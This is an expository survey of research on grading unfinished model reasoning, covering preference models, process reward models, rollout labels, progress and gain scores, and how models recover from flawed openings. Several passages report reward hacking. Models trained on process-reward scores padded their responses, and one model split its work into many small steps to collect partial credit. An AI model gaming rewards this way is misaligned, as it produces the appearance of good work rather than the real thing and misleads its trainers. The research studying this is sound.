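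The participants had all learned the same dollar amounts within each game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions changed how people used those amounts, not the amounts themselves. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a latent reward directly from choices. Two developers could show the same clips to similar people who had learned the same dollar amounts, ask different questions, and infer different rewards.

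Outside such games, nobody tells raters how much each outcome is worth. The experiments therefore can't show whether people have a stable reward in mind before they hear the question, or work out an answer in response to it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other research in which people changed their ratings when they believed a system would learn from them. They think ratings of chatbot responses are more like survey answers than observations of a fixed preference. If so, "Which opening is better?" may have no single answer until the rater knows whether to judge the text so far or its likely ending.

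One defence of simple preference models is that they don't have to describe human thinking accurately as long as the learned reward leads to good behaviour, as it often has with partial return. Even Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple model, including regret. A developer might also choose a less realistic model to save computation, since learning with regret requires repeatedly estimating the best possible play.

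The behavior that learned rewards produce is a better test of a preference model than its fit to people's choices alone. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge clips by partial return, their choices matched that rule much better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to comparatively poor driving, which the researchers attribute to partial return's identifiability problems. They could detect the failure because they knew the true dollar amounts. Chatbot developers usually have to judge results by collecting more human ratings, which raises the same question about what the raters are judging.

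Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of choices, each made by a different rule. A developer can learn from judgements by partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgements by regret that buying the ticket was a mistake. For an unfinished response, the developer could similarly ask one group of people whether the text so far is good and another whether it is likely to end well.

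## Half-written mathematics: correct so far, likely to succeed, or useful

Developers of graders for mathematics have asked whether a half-written solution is correct so far and whether it is likely to succeed. More recently, they have also asked whether it helps a solver. These three questions are easier to compare in mathematics than in most kinds of writing, because a program can check the final answer to many problems and people can usually agree on whether a step is right.

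### Four ways to start a sum

Suppose a small language model has to compute 16/64 + 19/95. With no steps written yet, it has a 60% chance of reaching the correct answer, 9/20. The table lists four possible first steps, with an invented probability of success after each.

| First step | Correct? | Chance of a right answer | Change from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have to add 16/64 and 19/95." | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
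| "Dividing top and bottom by 16 and by 19 gives 1/4 + 1/5." | Yes | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| "A common denominator is 64 × 95 = 6,080." | Yes | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| "Cancelling the 6s and the 9s gives 1/4 + 1/5." | No | 0.95 | +0.35 |

Crossing out matching digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction, since it would turn 26/64 into 2/4. But it happens to give the right result for these two fractions, so the model is left with the same easy sum as after the valid division.

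A grader checking for correctness passes the first three steps and fails the cancelling. A grader judging likely success ranks the cancelling equal to the valid division and puts the common denominator last. The final column has the same order as likely success, but it also shows that restating the question achieved nothing and that the common denominator made the problem harder.

### Is each step correct?

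For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. In most of the work, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. A neutral step, like the first one in the table, was correct and reasonable but did not move towards the answer.

Valid but useless steps caused trouble even then. In an early phase, the labellers rated several alternatives for each step. The solution then continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps". Lightman and colleagues later showed labellers whole solutions from the model instead.

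"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained a process reward model to estimate the probability that each step of a solution was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem gave the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer mathematics and science exam questions, the same method scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% using a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% using majority voting.

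*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and proposes two rules: the final answer is right if every step is correct, and wrong if any step is incorrect. It follows that a step is correct whenever at least one solution containing it ends in the right answer. The cancelling is therefore a correct step, and so is "You will be there by noon" in the hasty train answer. The definition is simple, but it makes a step's correctness depend on its best completion.

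A stricter approach is to translate each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and see whether the checker accepts it. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps this way, so its labels mark the first step that is not justified. ProcessBench, the collection of worked solutions used to test error-finding, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A true step with no reason given can therefore fail LeanPRM's standard but pass ProcessBench's. A faulty translation can also lead to an error label. For example, one step relied on the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but was labeled an error because the Lean version used a library result in a form the checker did not accept.

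### How often does the solution end right?

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used rollouts instead in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and estimated this by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and checking the final answers.

A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. With many continuations, the soft labels for the four first steps would approach 0.60, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations for their training data, and with that many, all four steps would almost always get a hard label of 1. Even after the common denominator step, where each continuation has a 0.40 chance of success, the chance that all eight fail is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

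Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and found that hard labels based on four continuations were right 86% of the time. Using more continuations made the hard labels less accurate, which they attribute to false positives. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation, since a flawed step that a model can recover from one time in five would get a hard label of 1 in 59% of cases with four continuations and 83% with eight.

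Agreement was lower in a later test on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used seven models to write the continuations and compared the hard labels with human ones from the dataset that Lightman and colleagues had released. The hard labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched slightly less often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

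Some flawed steps got good labels because the model corrected them later, and some sound steps got bad labels because it made a mistake later. Xie and colleagues asked another model to find the successes that depended on explicitly correcting the step being judged, and counted them as failures. With a small model as the judge, agreement with people rose to between 67% and 69%. They argue that correctness should not depend on who finishes the solution, so they treat this dependence as noise in the labels. That is reasonable when grading correctness, but the likelihood of success does depend on who finishes the solution.

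### What it costs to confuse them

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, published in January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team measured the difference between judging whether a step is correct and predicting whether it will lead to success. They use "process reward model" only for a grader that judges whether the current step is correct, and call a grader that predicts future success a value model. They point out that training a process reward model on rollout labels also trains it to predict future success.

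They trained 7-billion-parameter graders on different labels and gave them two tasks. In one, the grader chose the best of eight complete solutions, and only the final answer counted. In the other, it had to find the first wrong step in the ProcessBench solutions or report that there was none.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | Best of eight, accuracy | Finding errors, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
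| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The larger set of rollout labels did best at choosing solutions but was far behind human labels at finding errors. The differences in the best-of-eight column are small, and majority voting beat all four graders with 66.2%. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which differ only in their labels for the same solutions. Rollout labels scored 0.6 points higher there at choosing solutions and 6.4 points lower at finding errors.

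The reversal occurs partly because wrong reasoning can still reach a right answer. When Zhang and colleagues hand-checked solutions with correct answers, they found errors in a substantial share, which grew as the problems got harder. A grader that rejects a correct answer because the solution cancels digits has judged the reasoning properly, but it loses a mark in the best-of-eight test if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer.

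ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. A grader trained on the Math-Shepherd labels identified the wrong step 3.8% of the time on average across the four sources of problems, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

How to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them estimates the chance that all the steps are correct. Values shouldn't be multiplied, because each one already takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose the chance of solving the fraction problem is 0.60 after the first step, 0.95 after the second and 1 at the end. The product is 0.57, although the answer is certainly right. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score alone worked best for graders trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for graders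 trained on human or model judgements.

Rollout labels were still useful as a check. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judging model agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the total. A grader trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judging model's labels. The same method at a larger scale produced a 7-billion-parameter grader that scored 73.5 on finding errors. On best of eight it scored 67.6%, higher than majority voting.

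In these tests, rollout labels worked best when a step counted as wrong only if all eight continuations failed. Requiring more than one success to count a step as correct made the graders worse at both tasks. A correct step can leave most of a hard problem unsolved, so a low success rate is weak evidence that the step is wrong.

### Progress under another model

*Rewarding Progress* measures a step's progress by how much the step changes the chance that a separate model, the prover, will succeed. With a very strong prover, this measure doesn't distinguish useful steps from restatements of the question.

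Using the model in training as its own prover doesn't help either. Training on final answers already credits each step, on average, with the change it makes to the model's own chance of success, so an extra reward equal to that change adds nothing. Also, if the model nearly always fails, these changes are close to zero.

One way to get a stronger prover is to give the same model several attempts and count a success if any is right. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of success on a single attempt after one possible step, and a 15% chance after another.

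| Attempts allowed | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 4 | 19% | 48% | 29 |
| 32 | 81% | 99% | 19 |
| 128 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |

Giving the prover a few attempts makes the difference between the steps much clearer, but giving it a great many hides the difference. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prover with four attempts gave better results than one with two or thirty-two.

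*Rewarding Progress* proves that a good prover meets two conditions. Its chances of success must vary enough across the steps that the model in training writes, and it must not rank those steps too differently from that model. Neither condition requires the prover to be stronger than the model. In searches for solutions with a 27-billion-parameter model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the larger model did as its own prover.

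In the search, a partial solution's score was the model's own chance of success plus a multiple of the progress made by the last step. Suppose that chance has just fallen from 0.60 to 0.55 for one partial solution and risen from 0.30 to 0.50 for another. Ranking by chance of success alone puts the first ahead, although its last step did harm, while ranking by progress alone puts the second ahead. If the model could finish only one of them, the first would still be more likely to succeed, so progress alone is a poor way to rank partial solutions. It helps when the search can keep several of them and explore from each.

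This search was over 8% more accurate than using a grader trained on final answers to choose among complete solutions, and it matched that method's accuracy with between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation. Adding progress as an extra reward in training raised accuracy by more than 7% over training on final answers alone.

Rollouts from a prover are expensive. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, estimate a step's contribution directly from the probabilities a model gives to possible answers:

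score = rise in log p(right answer) − average rise in log p(wrong answer)

Each rise compares the probability with and without the step. Restating the fraction problem should barely change either term, so it should score near zero. The method took 84% less time than rollouts. On PRMBench, a test of grading individual steps, a grader trained on these scores reached 58.8, compared with 49.6 for progress labels and 38.8 for rollout labels. The step scores were noisy for the earliest steps, when the model was still far from any answer.

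Neither this method nor progress penalises the cancelling step for being invalid. It makes the right answer more likely, so both reward it.

### Gain and the student solvers

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, apply the same idea to a whole prefix. They define its gain for a given solver as

gain(prefix) = P(solver succeeds from the prefix) − P(solver succeeds from nothing)

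The last column of the opening table shows gains. The gain for a longer prefix is the sum of the progress made by each step, measured with the same solver, because the intermediate chances cancel.

They measured gain with six small language models, which they call students. Seven other models wrote 20,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers made prefixes by cutting these off at several points between 10% and 90% of their length. Each student tried eight times to finish each prefix and eight times to solve the original problem without a prefix.

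On average, the students responded to the prefixes in similar ways. When the full solution reached the right answer, longer prefixes gave larger gains. When it failed, the gain was close to zero for short prefixes and fell sharply for longer ones, once the solution depended on the error.

Agreement on individual prefixes was only moderate, and weakest between students of very different ability. A prefix that reveals the right approach may help a weak student a lot but do little for a strong one that would have found it anyway, while a prefix that skips steps may help only the stronger student. Zhou and colleagues call the part of the gain shared across students intrinsic utility and the rest policy-dependent utility.

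They rescaled each student's gains and averaged them over the students to get a single score for each prefix. They then compared prefixes of solutions to the same problem, and labelled one as better if its score was clearly higher. Some pairs came from neighbouring points in one solution. Others came from different solutions and differed in length by no more than 5%, so that the grader could not do well just by favouring longer text. They used about 280,000 pairs to train the Prefix Utility Model with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating ties as even odds.

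The disagreement among students was also useful. A version of the grader that gave more weight to weak students was better at choosing solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, and one that gave more weight to strong students was better for the larger Qwen2.5 32B. We would expect this if a prefix's value depends partly on which model finishes it.

### More candidates, worse answers

Zhou and colleagues tested the grader with beam search, in which a model writes N continuations, the grader keeps the best few, and the model extends those into N new continuations. Each round added at most 256 tokens. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

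| Grader | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Process Q-value model | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Conditional reward model | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| Prefix Utility Model | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

With the Prefix Utility Model, final results improved steadily as the number of candidate prefixes grew. With the process reward model, which Zhou and colleagues present as a judge of step correctness, they fell from 44.0% with eight candidates to 23.0% with 100. A larger pool contains more prefixes that a grader overrates, and the search keeps them in place of better ones.

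This doesn't show that careful judgements of correctness would fail in the same way, because the process reward model was trained on labels from Math-Shepherd's rollouts. The model also scored a prefix by its lowest-scoring step. Zhang and colleagues found that this rule works better with human labels than with rollout labels, although it had worked better than averaging in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary tests on complete solutions.

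The lowest-step rule may also encourage padding, because restating a known fact is unlikely to produce a new lowest score, while a real calculation might. The examples in the paper fit this explanation. For a one-line calculation with two vectors, the process reward model selected a 478-token solution that repeated the method and started again after giving the answer, while the utility model selected a 240-token one. On a problem about a tangent line, both models selected solutions that failed. The process reward model's choice used 1,122 tokens and contained the right equation but never gave a usable final answer, while the utility model's choice used 318 tokens and made an algebra mistake in its last line.

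With Qwen2.5 3B, the process reward model's accuracy fell less, from 72.8% with 20 candidates to 69.2% with 100. On a second set of problems, accuracy fell by about a third for both models over the same range.

Training produced a similar pattern. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded a model only with the process reward model's scores, the model learned to write longer responses that scored well, but its accuracy fell. Rewarding changes in the utility score worked much better. Adding these changes to a reward for right answers raised average accuracy on a group of benchmarks from 55.2% to 58.1%, while adding the process reward model's scores lowered it to 53.6%.

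### What subtracting the baseline changes

Zhou and colleagues argue that gain separates the usefulness of a prefix from the difficulty of the problem. This is true when we compare prefixes of different problems. A prefix with a 90% chance of success has no gain if the solver would succeed 90% of the time without it. A prefix with a 50% chance has a gain of 0.4 if the solver would otherwise succeed 10% of the time.

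For one solver and one problem, however, the chance of success from nothing is the same number whichever prefix we are looking at. It therefore cancels when we compare two prefixes, a and b:

gain(a) − gain(b) = P(success from a) − P(success from b)

Gain and value must rank the prefixes identically, as they do in the opening table. A beam search compares only prefixes of the same problem, so subtracting the baseline cannot change which ones it keeps.

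Averaging over students doesn't bring the baseline back. To rescale a student's gains, Zhou and colleagues subtract that student's mean gain and divide by the standard deviation σ, with both calculated over all the training prefixes. For two prefixes of one problem, the difference in the training score is

average over students of [ P(success from a) − P(success from b) ] / σ

The baselines affect this expression only through σ, which sets each student's weight. Because both members of each training pair come from the same problem, the grader could have learned the same preferences from the students' values, weighted the same way.

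Averaging gives a judgement that doesn't depend on a single solver. Suppose two prefixes give a weak and a strong student these chances of success.

| Prefix | Weak student | Strong student | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 |

The average puts a first, although the strong student's values put b first. If we divide by σ, with σ at 0.3 for the weak student and 0.1 for the strong one, the weak student contributes +1 to the comparison and the strong one −0.5, so a still leads, but by less than the raw chances suggest. Without this division, a student whose success rate varies widely would dominate the result.

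The paper's closest test of gain against value compares the utility model with the process Q-value model, which learned value-style scores from the same pool of prefixes. As the candidates increased from eight to 100, the Q-value model rose from 45.0% to 53.0% and the utility model from 60.0% to 73.6%. Subtracting a constant can't reorder prefixes of one problem, so the utility model's advantage must have causes other than gain, although Zhou and colleagues say the comparison isolates gain's effect. The most likely causes are the use of several students, the treatment of unclear differences as ties, and the direct training on pairs with similar lengths, which they don't test separately.

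### Credit for a good start to a failed solution

If a solution begins well and then goes wrong, training on final answers alone discourages every step in it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed solutions from training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct part made up 34% of the steps.

They then tested whether these openings were worth keeping. On 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model attempted each problem 32 times. The researchers cut each failed attempt just before its first error and had the model continue from there 32 times. On eight problems, the model had failed all 32 original attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of these openings.

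Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often had the necessary knowledge but went off course. But a problem with 32 failed attempts could get up to 1,024 continuations. If each fresh attempt had a one in 500 chance of success, all 32 attempts would fail 94% of the time, while at least one of 1,024 would succeed 87% of the time. To show that the openings had a positive gain, the researchers would have needed to compare the continuations with an equal number of fresh attempts.

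Their training method uses one of the Qwen team's graders to find the first error in a failed solution. The part before the error gets half the reward of a right answer, and the rest gets zero. The method then subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem from each token's reward. Suppose a group has one right solution and three wrong ones, and the first half of each wrong one is correct. The four solutions average 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, so the group average is about 0.44. The right solution gets 1 − 0.44 = +0.56, the correct halves get 0.5 − 0.44 = +0.06, and the faulty halves get 0 − 0.44 = −0.44.

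If all four solutions fail, training on final answers gives the model nothing to learn from, because every solution scores zero. With partial credit, the correct halves get +0.25 and the faulty halves −0.25.

This reward depends on whether steps are correct, so the model can earn it as easily by restating the question as by contributing a useful idea. The model soon exploited this by splitting its work into many small steps, so that more of the text around an error counted as part of earlier, correct steps. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding the reward from the end of each correct opening, for as many tokens as the question contained. This greatly reduced the number of steps.

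With that change, a 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 35.4% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 33.7% after training on final answers alone. An 8-billion-parameter base model averaged 38.0%, compared with 36.6%. The larger model's gain was bigger when it had many attempts. On the two AIME sets, the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 tries rose from 53.3% to 59.9%.

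## Bad openings that are rescued, and those that are not

A wrong step ruins a solution only if it is left uncorrected. Reasoning models write long working before they answer, and they often go back over it and fix mistakes, as happens in the hasty train answer.

Suppose a model corrects a particular mistake with probability q and then does as well as if it had never made it. If an uncorrected mistake always leads to a wrong answer, then

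value after the mistake = q × value without the mistake

Suppose the model would solve a problem 90% of the time from a sound opening. The mistake reduces the value to 0.09 if q is 0.1, but only to about 0.86 if q is 0.95.

### After a wrong first step

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that people overestimate how well reasoning models correct themselves. They sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME questions from two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. Reasoning models often write "Alternatively" when they change approach, so the researchers treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. They then made the model answer immediately after that step, and classed the step as incorrect if the answer was wrong.

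When the first step was incorrect, the DeepSeek model's full solutions were about 40 percentage points less accurate. The difference was 43 points on the hardest group of questions and 33 on the easiest. Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern.

This correlation has several possible explanations. Even within a group, harder questions will tend to produce more wrong answers, both early and final. A first step can also count as incorrect without containing a mistake, because the model may not have reached the answer yet.

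To test for a causal effect, Liao and colleagues planted errors. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as a new first step. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

| Model | Accuracy after the correct version | Accuracy after the planted error | Second figure ÷ first |
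|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 0.52 |

The last column is a rough estimate of q. The versions differ only in the altered number, so here the error did cause the drop. But the error was in a nearly complete solution, which is very different from a mistaken first step. The sound reasoning around it could help a model recover the right number, but the finished look of the argument could also make the model less likely to recheck it.

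Qwen3-8B recovered from the error more often than the DeepSeek model, but it also lost the right answer more often when there was no error. It wrote about 8,000 further tokens in both cases, compared with about 1,000 for the DeepSeek model. Reconsidering more may help after a bad opening but hurt after a good one.

Liao and colleagues came closer to testing real first steps, using 53 competition questions, each paired with a flawed first step written by the DeepSeek model. The steps averaged about 1,355 tokens. They kept only steps from which both that model and a larger 14-billion-parameter model had failed to reach the right answer. Most of the models they tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or roughly two to six questions, when they had to continue from these steps. The largest, Qwen3-235B, was unaffected and solved 47.2% of the questions.

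These losses are much smaller than 40 points, even though the steps were chosen because they were hard to recover from. The questions were difficult, so the models had less accuracy to lose. Still, the result suggests that the 40-point difference overstates the damage done by the first step itself.

Models that solved more problems were not always better at recovering from a bad opening. Two models developed from the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved many more of the questions than the original did when starting from scratch, but they lost more than nine points after a flawed first step, while the original lost 3.7.

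### The same mistake with different writers

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models repair mistakes in the first 100 tokens of a solution. A large Llama model introduced the mistakes, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. In one test, every model continued from the same altered openings, and in another, each model continued from altered versions of its own openings. The table gives results for five of the seven models on grade-school mathematics problems.

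| Model | Starting afresh | Shared openings with a mistake | Own openings with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 24.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 46.4% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 87.0% | 89.3% |

All five models solved most of the problems when they started from scratch, and their accuracies were within nine percentage points of each other. When they continued from the shared openings, their accuracy ranged from 8.8% to 87.0%. If we take accuracy from scratch as the value without the mistake, q is about 0.1 for Command R7B and 0.9 for DeepSeek R1. Any single score for these openings would therefore be badly wrong for at least one model.

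QwQ did much better with its own openings than with the shared ones. Silver and colleagues found that whether it began its usual self-checking depended on the style of the text it was continuing. Llama 3.3, which was not trained as a reasoning model, also made explicit corrections. In one solution, the altered opening put overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate. The model then corrected this to 1.2, the figure given in the problem, and recalculated.

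A mistake like this contradicts the question, which may make it unusually easy to find. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be easier to correct than natural ones. A model's own mistakes are at least plausible enough for that model to have written them.

The most encouraging results come from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct solutions by nine reasoning models and interrupted them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, with insertions such as a false step, an invented mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. On nearly all the mathematics problems, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight continuations. Early interruptions did more harm than late ones, and larger models were less affected.

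However, all nine models had already solved every problem used in the study, and most interruptions affected just one step of a correct solution. Irrelevant or misleading text could also more than triple the length of the reasoning, so a tight token limit could prevent recovery.

In one of the changes, another model reworded the solution so far without altering its content or introducing a mistake, and accuracy fell. The rewording had removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", which often come before a correction. A grader that checks whether each step is correct would have no reason to score the two versions differently, although the original was more likely to lead to the right answer.

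### Four tokens are not a first step

*The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, March 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the idea that the beginning matters. For each of 500 mathematics questions, the researchers took a right and a wrong solution and had the model continue 32 times from points along each. Qwen-Math-7B reached a correct answer 85.7% of the time when continuing from the first four tokens of a right solution, and 86.1% of the time from the first four tokens of a wrong one.

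But four tokens are only enough for a phrase such as "To solve this problem", which commits the model to nothing. Both solutions start from the same question, so their chances must be equal before the first token, and such a phrase hardly changes them. The flawed first steps in the tests by Liao and colleagues were hundreds of times longer.

The chances of success diverge as the solutions get longer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate when continuing from right solutions rose from 54.2% at the start to 96.2% after 512 tokens, while the rate from wrong solutions fell substantially.

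*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) looks at longer openings. For each model, the researchers chose ten AIME questions that it sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. They took one wrong solution to each, kept the first 15% and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model answered the same questions from scratch.

Because the questions were the same, their difficulty can't explain this drop. But the researchers chose the openings by whether the solutions reached the right answer, without checking whether the first 15% contained a mistake. Some openings from wrong solutions may have been correct but led towards a difficult method. Openings from right solutions raised accuracy, to 74.4% for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters.

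The researchers then let parallel attempts at a question exchange short summaries of their progress. In one test, every attempt began with the first 30% of a wrong solution, so any improvement had to come from how the model continued. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 28.8% of the questions correctly without summaries and 41.9% with them.

### Training a model to recover

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own bad starts. Their method is for problems the model already solves almost every time. Standard training compares several attempts at a problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them are right.

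The researchers started with a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and generated 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. On 2,147 of the problems, between 121 and 127 solutions were right. They took one wrong solution to each of these, cut it at nine points and estimated the chance of success from each cut. They chose the cut where that chance was closest to 50%, because results vary most there and the model can learn the most. They then trained the model to finish the problem from that point, rewarding each right answer.

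Average accuracy on five sets of problems rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems raised it to 40.7%. Training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty raised it to 44.0%, so the old problems became about as useful as new ones.

Kim and colleagues also tested how the models continued from the first 30% of right and wrong solutions to 131 problems.

| Model | Starting afresh | After 30% of a wrong solution | After 30% of a right solution |
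|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on wrong starts | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Training on wrong starts nearly halved the loss after a wrong opening, from 12.0 points to 6.5. Training on medium problems increased that loss to 16.9, so better overall performance doesn't explain the improved recovery. But the model trained on wrong starts also benefited less from right openings, a sign that it departed from correct reasoning more often. The choice of opening matters less as a model gets better at recovering. Here, the difference between a right and a wrong opening shrank from 32 points to about 19.

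Each model in this test continued from its own solutions, so the openings were not identical. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using 193 openings in which the researchers had changed one digit in the last calculation. Before reinforcement learning, the model recovered without announcing a correction in 7.8% of cases. Afterwards, it did so in 40.1% to 46.1%, depending on the training run. The openings were the same both times, so a scorer trained on the earlier model would now underrate many of them.

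Safety training has tended to affect mostly the first few tokens of a response. Training models to recover from harmful openings extends this effect to later tokens.

### Where a failed attempt becomes hard to save

When an attempt fails, the software can keep the beginning and have the model rewrite the rest. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, looked for the best place to cut. They took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems, cut each one at ten equally spaced points, and generated 16 continuations from each point. In the examples they plot, the chance of success is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low.

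*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that some attempts keep failing even when resumed from just before the reasoning goes wrong, while others reach a right answer at least once.

The sharp drop may reflect a lack of room to finish a correction rather than an inability to detect the mistake. Jeon and colleagues kept the whole response within its original limit of 8,192 tokens, so a later cut left less room for a correction. The same model used an average of about 7,680 tokens per attempt in their timing test on AIME 2024.

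Adding "Wait" or an instruction to the model's own text at the point where it was cut made little difference, but sending the same words as a user message worked much better. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose where to cut the text. The software then adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." and the model continues.

Across four models and six sets of problems, average accuracy was 55.3% with 16 attempts, each with at most one such correction, and 37.1% with 32 fresh attempts. The learned cuts also did better than random cuts or replacing the suspect attempts with fresh ones.

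The benefit shrank when the models could write longer responses. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 14.1 points at the original length limit to 5.3 when the limit was doubled. When the limit was tripled, the benefit disappeared for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but a DeepSeek model kept a seven-point gain. Many of the Qwen models' failed attempts may therefore have needed more space as much as a better opening.

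### Discarding weak openings early

If a model rarely recovers from a bad opening, leaving that solution unfinished can save computation. Liao and colleagues had models write the first 512 tokens of 64 solutions to each problem. They scored these openings with the Qwen team's step grader, had the models finish only the best 16, and took a majority vote on the answers. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

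| Model | All 64 solutions | Best 16 openings | Share of tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.2% | 41.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2% | 70.1% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8% | 68.9% | 28% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 57.6% | 57.9% | 29% |

The method used less than 30% of the tokens with almost no change in accuracy. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, the two DeepSeek models answered about four and one fewer correctly, while the other two models did slightly better.

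Most of the saving comes from finishing fewer solutions. Finishing 16 random solutions would use 25% of the tokens, slightly less than this method, so the scores are worth using only if they pick better openings than chance. Liao and colleagues report that in a test with the 32-billion-parameter model, selection consistently beat ordinary sampling when the openings were longer than 512 tokens. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

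In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) discard candidates even earlier, before the current step is complete. This reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering final performance on mathematics problems. They also prove that the risk of discarding the best candidates falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

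Some discarded openings would still have led to right answers, so failing one of these tests doesn't prove that an opening can't be rescued. Liao and colleagues don't report how many right answers their method lost this way, and the number can't be calculated from the accuracy after a majority vote.

Suppose 16 of the 64 openings are sound and lead to a right answer 60% of the time, while the other 48 are flawed and do so 20% of the time. Each group would produce 9.6 right answers on average. Discarding the flawed openings would lose half of the right answers, but it would raise the share of right answers among the finished solutions from 30% to 60%, which would help the majority vote.

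The lost answers matter more when one right answer is enough, as when a program can check a proof. If every opening for a hard problem has a 5% chance of success, whatever its score, 64 attempts will include at least one success 96% of the time, compared with 56% for 16 attempts.

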